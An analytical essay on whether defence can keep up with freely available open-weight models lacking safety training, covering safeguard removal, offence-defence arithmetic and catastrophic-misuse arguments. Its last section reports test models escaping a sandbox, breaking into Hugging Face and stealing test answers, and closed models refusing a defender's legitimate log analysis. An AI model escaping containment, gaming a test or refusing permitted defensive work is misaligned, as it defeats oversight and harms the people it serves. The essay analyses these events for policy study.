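# Can defence keep pace when language models without safety training are freely available?

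## Open-weight models, safety training, and attack and defence

An open-weight language model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful text, and they hold what the model has learned. Moonshot AI, Z.AI and DeepSeek in China publish open-weight models, as does Google in the United States. The most capable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closed, which means that the developer keeps the weights and customers send text to its servers and get text back.

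Open-weight models let people keep their data on their own machines, adapt a model to their own work and study how it works internally. They also let people remove the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Some people think that as downloadable models improve, some malicious uses will succeed whatever defenders do. Others argue that defenders gain at least as much from these models as attackers do, and still others that the delay before open-weight models match closed ones leaves time to prepare.

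### Weights without the recipe

Training is the expensive part of making a model, and it produces a file that is easy to copy. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, among the strongest open-weight models of 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

Many people call open-weight models "open source", but that overstates how open they are. Open-source software comes with the code anyone needs to rebuild it. The equivalent for a language model would include the training code and an account of the training data, and most developers withhold at least one of these. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that supplied the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition. A public consortium in Switzerland did publish everything, but that is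 the exception. Licences can also fall short of open source. Kimi K3's licence requires companies that sell access to models and have revenue above $20 million over twelve months to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Willison credits Moonshot with using the term "open weight" throughout.

Outsiders need the training data to rebuild a model or fully audit it, but they can change its behaviour for misuse with the weights alone. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) accordingly treats access as a spectrum and places the critical boundary at the point where the weights become public. After that point, licence terms do little to prevent misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta's open-weight models, which Chinese military researchers allegedly used although the licence prohibited it.

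### Safety training and its removal

After the first and longest stage of its training, a language model predicts text and has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers then train it further to answer questions helpfully and to refuse requests for things like working malware. Training it to refuse is called safety training. This adjusts the same weights that hold everything else the model has learned, so there is no separate safety component that a developer could harden. Safety training mostly changes the model's behaviour and leaves much of its knowledge in place.

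Some unrestricted models never had safety training. One is GPT-J, a small model that a volunteer research group released in 2021. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) names it as the basis of WormGPT, a model built for cybercriminals. More often, somebody removes the safety training after release, usually by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model a little more on new examples. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a small number of harmful examples can be enough, and an attacker can prompt the model to write them. This admission carries some weight because Z.AI, which makes the open-weight GLM models, co-wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safety training unintentionally.

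Sometimes an open-weight model has hardly any safety training to remove. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, gave DeepSeek V4-Pro a series of hacking tasks for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. The model occasionally refused, but it complied after the testers repeated the request a few times at most.

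The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or motive to remove a model's safeguards themselves, and identifies highly motivated attackers as the concern. But the safeguards need to be removed only once. Tse and colleagues sort potential misusers into four tiers, from ordinary users to groups with resources comparable to a developer's, and point out that a team near the top can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone below. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) counts thousands of open-weight text models already fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. Forecasts of misuse should therefore assume that an unrestricted copy of any popular model will be available soon after release, unless researchers find a way to make safeguards survive tampering.

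### Controls that end at release

The developer of a closed model has other safeguards besides safety training. It runs the servers, so it can watch for suspicious use, screen requests and answers with classifiers (separate filtering programs), and close the accounts of people who break its rules. It can also repair a safeguard when someone finds a way round it, and switch the model off if it proves too dangerous. According to AISI, all these options depend on controlling access, and releasing the model's weights ends them permanently.

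| Control | Closed model | Open-weight model on a private machine |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Developer can scan requests for signs of misuse | Developer sees nothing |
| Filters on requests and answers | Run on the developer's servers, out of the user's reach | User can leave them out |
| Banning users | Developer closes the account | There is no account |
| Updating safeguards | Reaches every user at once | Reaches only users who choose to install it |
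| Withdrawal | Developer stops serving the model | Existing copies go on working |
| Safety training | Applies, though some prompts get round it | Applies until someone removes it |

Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. The company also released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. If that model had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could only have issued a corrected version and asked people to switch.

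The closed column makes the controls on closed models look more reliable than they are in practice. Users find prompts that get past the safeguards, and some developers sell a fine-tuning service that customers have used to override safety training without having the weights. A developer can keep fixing the controls on a closed model, but it cannot fix those on an open-weight model after release. Developers of open-weight models still control what they do before release, above all which material they leave out of the training data. How well that omission holds up against tampering is a separate question.

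### Private machines and rented servers

AISI's description of released models as "beyond monitoring" fits copies that people run on their own machines, but a great many users of open-weight models rent access from a hosting company instead. The company loads the weights onto its servers and charges by the token, a fragment of a word. Willison counted seven providers offering Kimi K3 on the day of its release. By November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* listed more than two dozen hosted versions of Z.AI's GLM-5.3.

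A company that hosts an open-weight model can log requests, filter them and ban customers, as the developer of a closed model can, even when the model itself refuses nothing. Whether to do so is each host's own business decision, and a customer turned away by one host can try another. Still, a person who plans a crime through a hosted model leaves records with a company, which they could avoid by running the model privately.

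The cost of running a model privately depends heavily on its size. The main requirement is enough fast memory to hold the weights. Google says Gemma 4 12B, a small model with 12 billion parameters, needs about 27 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and under 7 gigabytes when compressed to 4 bits, plus some extra for the text being processed. A gaming graphics card can run the compressed version, and the smallest Gemma models run on phones.

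Kimi K3 is more than two hundred times larger. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of widely used software for running models, says that it barely fits on a server with eight of NVIDIA's B300 chips and otherwise needs at least sixteen of the slightly older B200s. This is data-centre equipment, but anyone can hire it. In July 2026 Hyperstack, a cloud company, priced a cluster of 32 older chips able to run Kimi K3 at $64 an hour. The customer controls the software and the company supplies only the machines, so this arrangement is somewhere between a hosted model and a private one.

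People can run a strong model on cheaper hardware if they accept slow output, though this is less practical for long tasks. A hobbyist replying to TechTechTech's Hacker News post on *GLM-5.2* described running a compressed copy of that model, then one of the best available, on a home computer with 512 gigabytes of ordinary memory and two consumer graphics cards. The parts had cost $2,400, before memory prices rose, and the machine produced about six tokens a second, or roughly half a million a day. These figures rest on one person's forum comment. By comparison, AISI allowed the models it tested up to 100 million tokens for a single attempt at a long simulated network intrusion. Models read faster than they write, so dividing that total by the hobbyist's daily output would not give an accurate running time. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a hosted run of that length would cost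 $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Someone with bad intentions must therefore choose between running a model cheaply and quickly but visibly, and running it privately but slowly or at greater expense. Tse and colleagues conclude that misuse of the very largest open-weight models is mainly limited to well-resourced actors. That seems right for fine-tuning such a model, but $64 an hour to run a copy that somebody else has already stripped of its safety training is not much of a barrier to an organised criminal group. Smaller models also keep getting better. Mozilla put the best model that fits on a single chip 23 points below the overall leader on a general index of ability. That gap is wide, but the index does not measure whether a given crime requires the leading model.

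### The balance between offence and defence

Whether freely available models without safety training lead to more harm depends on the defenders. Military scholars developed the idea of an offence-defence balance to compare what an attacker and a defender must each invest to win. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) credits Garfinkel and Dafoe with bringing the idea to cybersecurity in 2019 and asking what happens as both sides invest more. In AI, the term describes how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to prevent or limit the damage.

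Corsi and colleagues offer the most systematic list of what moves this balance. They take society as a whole to be the party at risk, in place of one defender facing one attacker, and name six elements:

- raw capability, or what the system can do with no safeguards in the way
- accessibility and control, or who can use it as it stands
- adaptability, or how easily people can modify it
- proliferation, or how it spreads
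- safeguards, including monitoring
- sociotechnical context, meaning the laws, politics and infrastructure of the world that receives it.

They regard the technology as broadly neutral and think the balance can favour attack in one field and defence in another. But they expect that attackers will often have the easier job, since exploiting an existing weakness takes less coordination than defending everything. In their scheme, either tight control of access or robust safeguards may hold back misuse of even a very capable system.

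Publishing weights opens both bottlenecks at once. It also makes a model more adaptable and helps it spread, without changing its raw capability. Of the six elements, context is therefore the main one that defenders can still influence after a release. The framework offers little help here because it attaches no measurements to any element, and the two aspects of context it singles out, geopolitical stability and the strength of regulation, indicate little about how fast a hospital can install a software fix.

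A more practical breakdown starts with cost, because a defender has to pay to protect every machine while an attacker may need only one flaw. Speed matters because attackers can use a known weakness until the repair reaches the people who need it. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) cites hospitals as notably slow to repair when it sets out the case that AI favours attackers. The number of attempts matters too, since a failed AI-generated attack costs little to repeat, while a hasty defensive change can break the service it was meant to protect. Once an attacker has got in, the size of the damage and the speed of recovery also matter. Good backups don't keep intruders out, but they can reduce an otherwise ruinous attack to a short disruption.

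*Cybersecurity AI* goes on to dispute the case it describes. In its experiment, AI agents competed in hacking contests where each side attacked the other's machines while keeping its own running. When the researchers counted a defence as successful only if the service stayed available, they found no statistically significant difference between the rate of successful defence and the rate at which attackers gained initial access, a result they call near-parity. This does not show that the rates are equal, though, and both sides in the contest had the same tools and gave the task the same attention. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that an attacker who invests something beats a defender who invests nothing. Many small organisations are closer to that situation than to the contest.

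### What "keeping pace" could mean

Keeping pace could mean that defenders prevent every attack, that they prevent catastrophe, or that they keep total harm from rising. Defenders can meet one of these standards while failing another.

In an invented example, criminals make 1,000 attempts in a year, ten succeed, and each success costs its victims $1 million, for a total of $10 million. A few years later, better models allow 10,000 attempts and fifty succeed, but backups and faster repair have cut the cost of each to $150,000. Total harm has fallen to $7.5 million even though five times as many attacks succeeded. These averages cannot show whether defenders have prevented catastrophe, because that depends on how bad the worst of the fifty might have been.

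Tse and colleagues use a standard closer to the last two. They consider a release unacceptable when the danger it creates outpaces society's ability to absorb it, so the same model might be tolerable in a well-prepared country and intolerable in a badly prepared one. They also want developers to judge each release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what people could already do with other tools. This matters for any claim about total harm, because total harm can rise for reasons unconnected with open-weight models. They acknowledge a weakness in this approach, which is that a series of releases can add a lot of risk in total even if each release adds only a little.

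The sensible standard depends on the kind of attack. For software, total harm is the more natural measure, because intruders were breaking into computer systems every day long before language models existed and preventing every attack was never realistic. A single successful attack with a biological agent that spreads from person to person could do more harm than decades of smaller incidents, so preventing catastrophe there is nearly the same as stopping every attempt.

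## The argument that some attacks will eventually succeed

If defenders have to stop every attempt, enough attempts will beat almost any defence. Some people conclude that unrestricted models must lead to a successful attack sooner or later. They usually make the case in pieces, in writing about biosecurity or release policy. Put together, it has five premises:

1. Unrestricted models keep improving, so they can help with more and more serious harm.
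2. Nobody can undo a release.
3. Many people can therefore try to use these models to cause harm.
4. Some of them will.
5. Defenders have to stop every attempt, while attackers need only one success.

The conclusion is that some attack will eventually succeed, whatever defenders do.

### What the holders of the argument say

*The Open-Weight Problem* (Kim, 2026), a short explainer for people who work on policy, describes open-weight models as "unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good". Kim writes that attackers can remove a model's safety training and can also fine-tune it on specialist literature, such as virology protocols. Kim expects this fine-tuning to make the model far more capable in that area, but gives no measurement of the gain.

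The Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, puts the first premise usefully in *Guardrails Under Test*. It says that a model's capability sets the upper limit of the threat, and that within that limit, how readily the model cooperates matters most. An unrestricted model cooperates with anyone, so capability is the only limit left, and that limit rises with each generation of models.

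On the second premise, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that, without substantial progress in safety work, each new release is "another uncontrolled experiment on the public". They don't think harm is inevitable, and they propose stronger safeguards, better preparation by society and common standards for release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* points to a difficulty with release standards. A developer that cannot recall its model has to make the right decision the first time, but tests may be better at detecting danger than at showing that a model is safe.

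The third premise is that AI could increase the number of people able to attempt serious harm. *Dark Speculation* (2025) summarises an argument by the AI policy writer Holden Karnofsky that hardly anyone both knows how to make a biological weapon and wants to use one, but AI could give the skills to people who already have the motive. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, could do far more damage with AI assistance. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) makes the strongest claim, that orders of magnitude more people could gain the necessary skills and that the risk would grow by orders of magnitude as a result.

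Some people will almost certainly try. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports interviews with former Boko Haram members who said they began using AI years ago. It is much less clear that many people will try the kind of attack most central to the argument. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* notes that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt, and that many of the predicted threats remain hypothetical. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses.

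The fifth premise is strongest for contagious diseases. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* argues that a single biological attack could spread worldwide before anyone mounted an effective defence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose that attackers make n attempts, that each succeeds with probability p, and that the result of one has no bearing on the others. The chance that a single attempt fails is 1−p, and the chance that they all fail is (1−p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

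1−(1−p)^n.

If a defence stops 99.9% of attacks, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is about 63%. Raising the rate to 99.99% cuts that chance to about 10%.

When p is small, the chance of at least one success depends almost entirely on n multiplied by p, the expected number of successes. Defenders therefore lower that chance only if p falls by a larger factor than n rises. If defenders halve p while attackers double n, the product stays the same. Two thousand attempts at p = 0.0005 give one expected success and a 63% chance of at least one, just as before.

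This is the strongest part of the argument, because cheap models can raise n very quickly. But the formula makes three assumptions that matter here and often don't hold.

The first is that every attempt has the same chance of success. Suppose ten experts each have a 1% chance, and then a model enables 990 amateurs to try, each with a chance of one in 100,000. The number of attackers grows a hundredfold, but the expected number of successes rises only from 0.1 to about 0.11. The claim that orders of magnitude more people means orders of magnitude more risk therefore holds only if the newcomers are nearly as good as the experts. A sufficiently capable model might make them that good, but that has to be shown separately from the growth in numbers.

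The formula also treats attempts as independent. Many attackers will download the same few models and look for the same weaknesses, so they will tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a shared flaw exists. If it does, each of 1,000 attempts has a 1% chance of success, and if it doesn't, none can succeed. The average chance per attempt is still one in a thousand, and the expected number of successes is still one. But the chance of at least one success is now only about 10%, and if the flaw exists, defenders face about ten successes. Shared weaknesses therefore make it less likely than the simple formula suggests that any attack succeeds, but they increase the number of successes to expect when one does.

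Finally, p changes over time, rising as attackers learn from failed attempts and falling as defenders do. Most serious attacks also need several steps to work, so p is the product of the chances of success at each step. With five steps at 50% each, p is about 3%. If a model raises two of those steps to 90%, p rises to about 10%. If defenders then cut one of the remaining steps to 1%, p falls to about 0.2%, lower than before the model existed. A defender who can make one necessary step very hard therefore doesn't have to keep up with the model on the others.

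*Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* relies on controls on DNA synthesis, specialised equipment and materials to defend against biological attacks, and argues that these would work about as well whether models are open or closed. That holds only if an attack requires those things. Such controls also offer much less protection against software attacks, where most or all of the steps can take place on a computer.

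### What "eventually" requires

The argument that an attack will eventually succeed depends on how the risk changes over time. If the yearly chance of a successful attack stays at 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after ten years and 63% after a hundred. With any constant yearly risk, however small, the chance of at least one success approaches certainty over time.

A successful attack may not be inevitable if the risk falls each year. Suppose the risk is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that. The yearly risks of 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on add up to 2%, so the chance that an attack ever succeeds is about 2%, even if attackers keep trying forever.

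| Yearly risk, starting at 1% | Chance of a success within 10 years | Within 100 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 9.6% | 63% | Certain |
| Falls to a half in year two, a third in year three, a quarter in year four | 2.9% | 5.1% | Certain |
| Falls by a tenth each year | 6.3% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Halves each year | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Some attack is certain to succeed eventually if the yearly risks add up to infinity or if any single year's risk is 100%, but not otherwise. The second row of the table shows why this certainty can be a poor guide to policy. Eventual success is certain there, but the chance of a success within the first million years is only about 13%.

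The argument therefore also needs the premise that defences will improve too slowly. People who think defenders benefit at least as much from the same models reject that premise, so calling successful attacks inevitable assumes the answer to the main point in dispute.

That doesn't make the falling-risk reply correct, though. The yearly risk is roughly the number of attempts that year multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. If attempts double every year, the chance of success has to fall by three quarters each year for the yearly risk to halve. That would be hard for hospitals and small companies to achieve.

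New models are a bigger problem for the reply. Suppose each generation of models adds a 1% risk of a successful attack in its first year, and defenders then adapt well enough to halve that risk every year. Each generation adds only about 2% over its whole life. But if a new generation with the same initial risk comes out every year, the combined risk from old and new models soon levels off at about 2% a year. The long-run chance of a successful attack would then still approach certainty, even though defenders adapt very well to every model. For the yearly risk to fall towards zero, each new generation has to start out less dangerous than the last, relative to the defences in place at the time.

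Some attacks might eventually succeed if models stop getting better at the tasks that matter for an attack. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) considers what happens when performance in a field approaches a limit. Defenders can then no longer count on having a better model than attackers, so the outcome depends on whether the ability itself favours attack or defence. The risk can fall permanently if it favours defence, but if it favours attack, even a better model may not help defenders. The paper gives the example of a very capable protein predictor, which might still struggle to find a cure for a toxic agent developed with a weaker model.

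There is some reason to expect attackers to have the advantage. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, examined when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) reports their conclusion that publication will probably favour attackers more as AI models become more capable and complex. They call this tentative, and two of the factors they list show why: whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, and how well each side can absorb and apply it. Both vary a great deal between kinds of attack, so a single answer for all misuse is unlikely. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) takes a similar view of cybersecurity alone, arguing that a verdict on which side is ahead is probably not very useful because the aim in either case is to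 move the balance further towards defence.

### Some attack and some catastrophe

The argument may mean only that somebody will commit a successful crime with the help of an unrestricted model. That is almost certainly right, but it has few consequences for policy, because some crimes of every kind succeed. Burglars succeed every day, and nobody concludes that locks have failed. The argument matters much more if it means that some catastrophic attack will succeed, but the evidence for the weaker claim doesn't establish this one. Thousands of successful frauds show that there are many attempts at fraud and that each has more than a tiny chance of success. They reveal very little about how many people will try to cause a pandemic or how likely each attempt is to succeed.

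*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) splits the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into the rate of attempts, the rate of success and the severity of a successful attack. It judges that AI-assisted planning is "likely or probable" to increase both rates, but considers an increase in severity only a "realistic possibility". It also warns that the overall effect of the conflicts it studies could be lower than its assessment or significantly higher, particularly for biological attacks.

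*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, an online essay, estimates the expected deaths from releasing open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. It puts them at about 100,000 more a year than if only closed models with good safeguards had this ability. Most of these expected deaths come from an added chance, somewhat more than 0.1% a year, of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the essay says killed around 30 million people.

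Those figures are only roughly consistent. A 0.1% annual chance of 30 million deaths gives 30,000 expected deaths a year. To reach 100,000, the added chance would have to be about 0.33%, or some of the pandemics would have to be much deadlier than COVID-19. The essay calls its estimate quite uncertain and says it depends heavily on how many bioterrorists are at least slightly competent. Nobody has a good count of them, so the true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower.

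Still, this number seems too large to dismiss, and it doesn't depend on anything being inevitable. At a constant 0.1% a year, the cumulative chance of such a pandemic would take nearly 700 years to reach 50%, but the expected deaths would start in the first year. The case for worrying about unrestricted models is stronger when it rests on expected harm rather than certainty, because defenders can then reduce the danger without having to eliminate it.

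### Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the most ambitious version of the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which is about technology in general. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey balls are technologies that bring both benefits and harms. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, but it keeps drawing and cannot put a ball back.

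The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. States have a limited ability to stop their citizens from doing things that nearly everyone opposes. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. And people's motives vary so widely that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

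Of the vulnerabilities Bostrom describes, the one he calls "easy nukes" is the closest to unrestricted models. Nuclear weapons turned out to need materials that are rare and hard to process, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one at home from ordinary materials. Governments could not have persuaded or deterred everyone, so cities would have been destroyed. In the formula, p would be close to one for each person who tried, so even a very small n would be enough. This makes the hypothesis stronger than the ordinary argument, which needs many attempts.

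The hypothesis also counts an event as devastating only if it kills at least 15% of the world's population or cuts world economic output by more than half for over a decade. Of the roughly eight billion people alive, 15% is 1.2 billion, about forty times the essay's figure for COVID-19 deaths. A model could therefore contribute to a terrible pandemic that falls far short of Bostrom's threshold.

Humanity has made a great many inventions without destroying itself, which suggests that inventions capable of destroying civilization are rare, but not that there are none. Bostrom argues, plausibly, that our survival so far may have been luck. Nuclear bombs happen to be difficult to build, and nobody knew in advance that they would be. Technologies that give individuals new powers may also differ from past inventions.

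Another reply is that the urn also contains defences. If a vaccine platform or a better indoor air filter arrives first, it may turn what would have been a black ball into a grey one, so the order matters. Bostrom accepts this, and recommends speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. But open release makes it harder to choose the order, because a model that helps people design vaccines may also help them work on the pathogens that vaccines protect against.

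The most important objection to applying the hypothesis to language models is that a model alone does not make destruction on that scale "easy", so it is not the black ball. A model can carry out nearly all of a software attack, but it is hard to see how such an attack would kill 1.2 billion people. A pandemic might conceivably be that deadly, but even with a model's knowledge and guidance, an attacker would still have to obtain materials and carry out laboratory work. That barrier could disappear if automated laboratories become common and accept orders without checking them, which is a reason to protect the physical steps.

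People also object to Bostrom's remedies. Besides influencing the order of inventions, Bostrom considers much stronger preventive policing, including surveillance of everyone, and much stronger global governance. He acknowledges that either could help a tyranny take and keep power, which might itself be a catastrophe. This objection doesn't show that the hypothesis is false, but it means that people who accept the hypothesis still have to weigh a small chance of devastation from misuse against a small chance of permanent oppression.

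Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. This claim is modest and hard to dispute, and because it has no date, no number of peaceful years could refute it.

### The Belfer Center's predictions

The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard's Kennedy School, published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* on 15 October 2026. The computer scientist Stephen Casper is the paper's first author. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work backwards to find the likely causes. The paper applies this method to the first major terrorist attack that AI makes possible. It studies how particular mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack, and illustrates this with two hypothetical scenarios. It ends with nine falsifiable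 predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack of this kind may occur.

Casper explained the work in an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*. A major event is a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, thresholds that also appear in some laws on frontier AI. This is far below Bostrom's bar and far above an ordinary crime. Casper described two things that he thinks can be predicted:

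- The harm will probably come through a cyber, biological or chemical attack, the three areas that AI companies and government institutes already worry about most.
- The model will probably be either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards.

The first could prove wrong because of a conventional attack. Juelich, who also co-wrote the pre-mortem, reports that investigators from the US Government Accountability Office got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to produce viable plans for terrorist attacks, including bombings in American cities. If terrorists used such a plan and killed more than 50 people with conventional explosives, the attack would meet Casper's definition of a major event without being cyber, biological or chemical. This seems plausible, given the preference for cheap and reliable methods that the Combating Terrorism Center describes.

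The second prediction is harder to get wrong. It leaves out closed models with good safeguards, but after a major attack most people would say the safeguards had been poor, whatever they thought beforehand. A fair test would need somebody to rate each model's safeguards before the attack. Investigators would also have to find out which model the attackers used, which may be difficult if they ran it on their own machines. The prediction also covers both open-weight and closed models, so it could come true even if open-weight models played no part.

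Predictions of this kind describe how a first attack would happen if there were one, so they cannot show that an attack is inevitable, and Casper doesn't present it that way. He told Pazzanese that the aim is to help prevent such an attack or, failing that, to speed up a better-informed discussion afterwards so that it doesn't happen a second or third time.

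## The argument that the same models help defenders

A model that finds a weakness in a hospital's network for a criminal can find the same weakness for the hospital. Some people conclude that open-weight models will help security more than they harm it, because defenders have more to gain from them. They apply this argument mostly to software, where finding a weakness is the first step towards repairing it.

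### Why wide access could favour defenders

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. Security staff look for vulnerabilities in their own systems and often write exploits to test how serious the flaws are. Brian Williamson, a consultant whose clients have included technology companies, makes the policy case in an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank. He quotes the cybersecurity expert Anne Neuberger, who says that the first steps of exploiting a network and defending it "look exactly the same". If so, a developer can't easily make a model good at one and useless at the other.

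Defenders also have some advantages over attackers. Nearly every organisation has a reason to protect its computers, while few people attack them, and defenders as a group have far more money. They own the systems, so they can read the source code and logs, test without hiding, and fix the flaws they find. Defenders have these advantages collectively, but a small clinic may have less money and skill than the gang attacking it.

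Joshua Saxe, who has worked in security for many years, starts from the opposite observation, that defenders have been losing all along. His *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* (2026) objects to restrictions on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and describes as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits on its own. Saxe says the people his employers hired to test their defences by breaking in succeeded alarmingly often. Because attackers already had plenty of ways in, he argues, a model that finds more adds little. Defenders were short of labour, and he hopes that AI could eventually give them a hundred agents for every human security engineer.

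This explanation of how the same tool could help one side more than the other applies best to badly defended organisations. But attackers have had few ways into a well-defended product such as a web browser, and a model that finds them could give attackers something they didn't have. Saxe's main evidence is that attackers had not become noticeably more successful since AI tools arrived. That could change, and Saxe promises to say so if it does. The attacks of October 2026 are an obvious test of whether it has.

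Saxe also points to earlier disputes over security tools that could help attackers or defenders, such as strong encryption in the 1990s and Metasploit, a free toolkit for breaking into systems. People raised the same fears each time, and Saxe thinks those who expected defenders to benefit were right. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because Metasploit needed a knowledgeable operator, and a capable model can supply some of that knowledge.

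A company could offer a closed model to every defender, so none of this strictly requires open weights. Open weights matter when the closed model costs too much, refuses the work or might be withdrawn. The newsletter Resilient Cyber described Z.AI's GLM-5.2 as roughly equal to the best closed models for mainstream coding, six times cheaper, and impossible for a government to switch off. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that open models give defenders the same class of abilities available to attackers. Hugging Face has an interest in the matter because it runs the main website where developers publish open-weight models, and it has also had unusually direct experience of the problem.

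### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 an AI system broke into Hugging Face. It turned out to belong to OpenAI, which had been testing how well its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether AI agents can turn vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI (2026) says it tested several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. To measure the most the models could do, the company had made them less likely to refuse and had left off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

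The test environment had no direct internet connection. The models could install software packages only through an intermediary server, but they found a previously unknown vulnerability in that server's software. They then moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke in using stolen credentials and other previously unknown vulnerabilities, and took test solutions from its production database.

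Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the same events from the target's side. The intruder got in through the system that processes datasets and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend, reaching a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had tampered with the models and datasets on the public site.

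Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and this system detected the intrusion. Its staff then had to use a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the intruder had done. They first sent the log to closed models through commercial interfaces. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

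The team switched to GLM-5.2 and ran it on Hugging Face's own servers. The team says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also kept the log, which contained references to stolen credentials, inside the company.

Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July without knowing whose model had attacked it. According to the timeline in Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI got in touch that day to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On 19 July OpenAI traced the break-out from its own test environment. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials it had found in its investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

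### What one incident can show

Supporters of open models immediately cited the story. Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, wrote in its newsletter, The Batch, that it was a clear example of how open models make defence easier. Willison called it the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is hurting software security.

This single case shows that safeguards on closed models can obstruct a legitimate defender during an emergency, and that an open-weight model can be good enough to take over. Williamson goes further, writing that the Chinese model "succeeded in defusing the danger" and that AI defence matches AI offence. Hugging Face's account doesn't support this. The attack succeeded, and the intruder had been moving through the company's systems for a weekend by the time GLM-5.2 reconstructed what the intruder had done. The reconstruction helped the company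 respond, and it recovered quickly.

The incident also can't show whether open-weight models help defenders more than attackers, because the attacker was a set of closed models whose owner had turned off the safeguards. A fair comparison would require the number of attacks that unrestricted models make possible and the number of responses they speed up, which one incident can't provide. The incident does weaken the defenders' case in one respect, because OpenAI concluded that advanced models can find new ways into real systems without seeing the source code. Owning the code may therefore be less of an advantage than it used to be.

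Hugging Face was also an unusually capable victim, with the machines to run a large model and people who knew how. One commenter on the disclosure asked whether a smaller company could do the same analysis with a much smaller model. Another replied that four desktop AI machines could run GLM-5.2 well enough, and that this "does not cost a fortune". That may be right, but most small companies have neither the machines nor anyone to operate them.

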